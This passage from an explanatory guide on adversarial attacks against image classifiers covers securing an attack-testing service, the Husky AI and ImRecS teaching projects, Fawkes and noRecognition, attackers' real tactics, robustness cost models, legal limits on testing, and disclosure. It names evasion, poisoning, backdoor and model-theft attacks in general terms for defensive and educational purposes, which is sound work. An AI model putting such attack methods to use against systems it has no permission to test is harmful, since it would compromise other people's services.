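KServe's example sends its request without a login, which is acceptable on a private test cluster but not on the open internet. A December 2025 release of Kubeflow's platform added enforced authentication for KServe services. AO8 lets users sign in with Google or GitHub, which identifies them. Anyone can open such an account, so the service also needs a list of who may attack which model.

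The list of models must be closed as well. If a user could enter the web address of any classifier, the service would attack other people's systems on request, and the attacks would appear to come from the owner's server. The user could also use the service to reach addresses inside the owner's network that are normally closed to outsiders. In *run_job*, the model name in the request is only a key to a fixed list, so an unknown name produces an error.

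A limit on jobs per user keeps one person from occupying the worker. It also slows down anyone who wants to collect thousands of adversarial images to train a substitute or attack the production system.

#### Logs and updates

A useful log entry contains the user, the time, the model's hash, the attack settings, the seed and the outcome. KServe can record requests, responses or both, and since v0.18 its log entries include the time of each event. Recording complete requests and responses stores a second copy of users' pictures and working adversarial examples, so the log should either have the same access rules as the results or contain only a hash of each picture.

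The serving software needs regular updates. In December 2025, Kubeflow scanned 16 KServe container images and found 35 known vulnerabilities rated critical and 535 rated high. Such a scan overstates the practical danger because it counts every outdated package, including those an attacker can't reach. But some flaws do matter in practice. According to Spolti, KServe v0.18 fixed one that let requests bypass authorisation. Kubeflow's 2026 distribution includes that version.

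#### ImRecS and Husky AI

Two teaching projects show how these measures fit together. Sotiropoulos (2024), in *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, builds ImRecS, an image-recognition service around a pretrained CIFAR-10 network. Visitors upload a picture to a web application, which passes it to a separate program that runs the network. The application and the program run in separate containers on a Linux server. Sotiropoulos presents ImRecS as a way to demonstrate security concepts, not as a blueprint for a production system.

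A tester could add the attack to ImRecS as a third container, reachable only through a job queue. The container could read the weights but not change them, and it would have no internet connection. The web application would have no access to the weights, so a flaw in the upload page wouldn't expose them directly. The tester should submit the finished picture through the same upload page as any other. CIFAR-10 networks read 32 × 32 pictures, so ImRecS has to shrink ordinary photographs, and only a test through the real page shows whether the perturbation survives.

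Husky AI is a useful example for deciding what to protect. Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks* introduces it as a playground application where a user uploads a picture and learns whether it shows a husky. The security blog built the system, put it behind a website, and then diagrammed its parts and the connections between them. For the diagram, *Threat modeling a machine learning system* uses a standalone Microsoft tool that suggests possible threats for each connection. The blog's *Machine Learning Attack Series* then covers the attacks, most of which have a counterpart in an attack service.

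| Attack on Husky AI | Counterpart in an attack service | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many pictures until one is misclassified | A user floods the service with jobs | A limit per user |
| Stealing the model file | An intruder copies weights from the worker | Separate, read-only access to storage |
| Adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger for a wrong answer | Somebody replaces a registered model | A hash check before loading |
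| Hiding one picture inside another that appears when software shrinks it | The network reads a different picture from the one the user sees | Accepting only pictures of the network's input size |

Besides small perturbations like those in FGSM and PGD, the Husky AI series covers stolen model files, backdoors and attacks that exploit image resizing. High robust accuracy wouldn't protect a model from these. Starlog's *Red Teaming Machine Learning* notes that some of the project's notebooks depend on library versions from 2020 to 2022, so readers who want to repeat the exercises may need to install those older versions.

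## Use outside the laboratory, and what the law allows

Outside research, the best-known users of adversarial images are people who want to avoid recognition by cameras. Criminals who want to get past a classifier usually use easier methods.

### Fawkes

Fawkes is a free program that makes small changes to a person's photographs so that face-recognition software trained on them learns the wrong features for that person's face. A team at the University of Chicago released it in 2020, and by May 2022 it had over 840,000 downloads.

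FGSM and PGD attack a finished model, and the altered picture is the one the model misreads. Fawkes is a poisoning attack, which means that it tampers with the pictures a model learns from:

1. The user runs Fawkes on their photographs before posting them. The program shifts each one so that a recognition network places it close to somebody else's face.
2. A company copies the photographs and stores them under the user's name.
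3. A camera later takes an ordinary picture of the user. The software compares it with the stored ones and finds no match.

Suppose the software describes each face by a single number and treats two faces as the same person if their numbers differ by less than 1. The user's real face scores 2 and the altered photographs score 6, so a new picture from a camera, which scores 2, doesn't match them. But if the company also has one old, unaltered photograph, the new picture matches it because both score 2.

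The Fawkes team reported at least 95% protection in 2020, and 100% in tests against commercial recognition services. But Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022) that users can't change their perturbation once a company has copied the picture, while the company can choose its model afterwards. It can wait for a better recognition network that the old perturbations don't fool, or it can download Fawkes, alter photographs of its own and train on them, which is a form of adversarial training. Both approaches defeated Fawkes and a similar program called LowKey.

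Something like this had already happened by early 2021, when the Fawkes team found that a change to Microsoft's service had weakened the protection. The team released a new version that April, but an update can only protect photographs that users haven't posted yet.

### noRecognition

noRecognition is a project by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist, who presented it at the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026. It generates patterns to print on clothing and cars. A camera still records whoever wears one, but the detection software is meant to overlook them. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, Swearingen has run about 31 million tests and has patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

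Those tests were digital (Fast Company Middle East, *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026), and a pattern that beats one model often fails on others. Swearingen considers beating a single model a solved problem but is still searching for a pattern that works on many, so the claim about 11 detectors may rest on several patterns. The best pattern from such a long search is also likely to exploit quirks of the simulation, so a fair test needs detectors and cameras that were not used in the search.

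The project's test on a real camera doesn't fully meet that condition. Donut Media, a car channel, drove a wrapped Toyota past a licence-plate camera made by Flock Safety. But according to TechSpot, the 11 detectors Swearingen had already tried include software used in systems associated with Flock's cameras. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said in August. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a more mixed result. The camera still detected the car in its first wrap, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. A heavier covering did keep the camera from triggering, but Carscoops judged it wildly impractical, partly because people could spot the car immediately.

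A test with one car and one camera is weak evidence either way. The test would also need a run with a plain covering of the same size to show whether the pattern mattered or whether hiding more of the car was enough. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) also reports "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use", which is unsurprising given how much printing and photographing weakened the attacks described earlier.

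The hoodie still attracted 1,138 backers, who had pledged $194,103 by 4 September against a goal of $5,000, according to the blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026). In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

Serious testing is hard to arrange. Weckert, an artist who took an adversarial garment to a public square in Berlin, notes that outsiders can't check how the government's systems react. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train against them, which also keeps independent testers from trying them. Buyers can't easily test the clothing themselves, because a camera gives no sign that it has recognised somebody. A person who relies on the pattern at a protest could be worse off than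 one who assumes the cameras work.

### What real attackers do

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems for gain mostly use simple tactics. One case study covers phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Pages that got past a commercial image-based detector used tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo, which require no knowledge of the model.

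Raff, Benaroch and Farris reach a similar view in a 2025 conference paper, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, based on eight widely cited cases. Most come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The table shows four of the eight.

| Case | What happened | What would help, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and collected $77 million | Registration in person and a cryptographic key |
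| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders trained a copy of the filter from data in email headers, then transferred attacks from it | Nothing in particular, because the system's other checks still worked |
| Cylance antivirus | Text that the product treated as a sign of harmless files made malware look safe | A robust model |
| Adversarial hat | A printed patch on a hat interfered with face recognition in a study | Cropping out the patch, or a person who notices it |

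Criminals took money in only one of the four cases, the tax fraud, and they did not need an adversarial perturbation. In the Proofpoint and Cylance cases, the people who found the weakness reported it to the company.

Raff and colleagues also doubt that many attackers will need white-box access. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead, with much less effort. Attacks are also less reliable without the weights. In tests they cite, run under realistic conditions, an attacker with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full knowledge. The 33% is lower than many of the transfer results described earlier because this attacker also had imperfect knowledge of the training data and classes.

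### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build a robust model, at least for now. They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every mistake costs the same, the two models break even at

z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can lose only 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench ranking is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The calculation also leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computation. The 40-step recipe described earlier takes about 42 times the usual amount.

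The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, as the paper acknowledges. A customer who got a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs c, a successful attack costs k times as much, and the robust model classifies a share R of the attacked inputs correctly. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust one is cheaper when

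k × p × R > (1 − p) × z

The table applies this to the leading CIFAR-10 model, for which R is 0.753 and z is 0.059.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | How many times as costly an attack must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 7.8 |
| 0.1% | 78 |
| 0.01% | 784 |

The advice holds for a photo-sorting program, where no mistake is 784 times as bad as another, but it may not hold for a system that approves payments or brakes a car, where one mistake could easily be that much worse.

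Estimating p is harder. The only trace of a successful adversarial example is a wrong answer, and few companies investigate every wrong answer, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that there are none. Raff and colleagues recommend that people carefully relabel a random sample of inputs to estimate the model's error rate. Every successful attack is an error, so the error rate is an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks. But for a model that is 95% accurate, that limit is about 5%, which is too high to distinguish an attack rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. The people relabeling the inputs would also have to examine the errors for signs of tampering.

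Adversarial attacks may also make up a larger share of all attacks in the future. Raff and colleagues expect them to become the easiest way in once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans. They think it should already be a priority for governments, banks and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products. Products that run on customers' machines are a special case because a buyer can take the software apart and get white-box access, as happened with Cylance. For everyone else, they prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring a verified account, retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working, or adding a second check that doesn't use machine learning.

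Testing is still worthwhile. A 40-step attack on the whole MNIST test set costs about 24 cents by the earlier estimate, whereas a robust model is less accurate for as long as it is in use. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend listing the plausible attacks on each model.

Testing matters most where a mistake can injure somebody. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes could make a self-driving vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle and swerve or crash. Such a simple pattern fits the view that real attackers don't need gradients, and it makes an attack easier to carry out. Someone testing such a system should therefore try crude patterns as well as PGD and, if the system fails, might add a different kind of distance sensor instead of retraining the network.

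### Permission to test

People who train a model and run it on their own computer don't need anyone's permission to attack it, but that changes when somebody else owns part of the system. An employee should get written approval that names the model, the dates, the maximum number of queries and the people who may see the results. A company that rents its servers also has to follow the cloud provider's rules on security tests and heavy traffic.

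The terms of service are the first limit on testing someone else's classifier. They often forbid users to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer the model or train a competing model on its outputs. Depending on the wording, the last rule could cover a substitute model like the one Papernot's group trained, even if the tester never sells it. A tester who breaks the terms may lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract, even if the test was not a crime.

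The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. On this reading, people exceed authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

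Sending an altered picture through a public upload page therefore looks much safer than using a stolen password to copy the weights. But the Court left open whether a written rule can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier can. Another part of the Act covers deliberate damage, which could matter if thousands of queries from a label-only attack slowed down the service. Raff and colleagues say that liability for adversarial machine learning is unclear under current law.

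Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, if the tester uses the results mainly to improve security. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. A weakness that lets a picture get through a content filter may well be a security flaw, but one that makes a pet classifier confuse two breeds probably isn't.

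Longpre and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and not to close the researchers' accounts for it. The second promise matters because a researcher without an account can't finish the test. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the classifier runs on another firm's servers, the tester has to check that firm's rules as well.

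Attacks on physical objects raise other legal questions. Cluley, a security blogger, notes that obscuring a number plate is illegal, which is why noRecognition's car patterns leave the plate uncovered. It is still unclear whether a patterned car body might itself become an offence. Altering a real road sign can endanger drivers and break the law whether or not it fools a classifier, so a tester should use a copy on private land.

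### Disclosure

A tester who finds a weakness in somebody else's classifier should normally report it privately and give the owner time to respond before publishing. A useful report includes the original and altered pictures, the date, the model version if known, the perturbation budget, the number of queries, and the success rate with the number of attempts. It should also state whether the altered picture still fooled the classifier when uploaded through the real page.

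Adversarial examples don't fit the usual disclosure process well. A software company can often fix a bug with one update, but retraining a classifier may take months and leave other adversarial examples in place. The same picture may also fool other companies' models, so the tester may have to warn several owners. When no quick fix exists, publishing the success rate without the picture or pattern informs customers while giving attackers less help. The ordinary channels can still work, as they did for the Proofpoint weakness, which received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a published response from the company.

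### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

The European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. The article also lists data poisoning, the kind of attack Fawkes uses.

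The article sets no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider has to decide what suits the system's risks and be able to justify the choice. Because the law covers detection and response as well as prevention, it doesn't necessarily require an adversarially trained model. Monitoring, a second sensor or a human check may be part of an acceptable defence, much as Raff and colleagues recommend.

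High-risk systems include those that use faces to identify people at a distance, screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 15 does not apply to a program that sorts holiday photographs. It mostly does not apply to cars either, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle-approval rules.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

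The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and gives developers, testers and standards writers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In its terms, Fawkes is a poisoning attack and noRecognition is an evasion attack. A hospital buying an image classifier could use these terms to ask whether the supplier has tested evasion by an attacker who sees only the labels. The taxonomy sets no pass mark, so the hospital would still have to decide what result is good enough.
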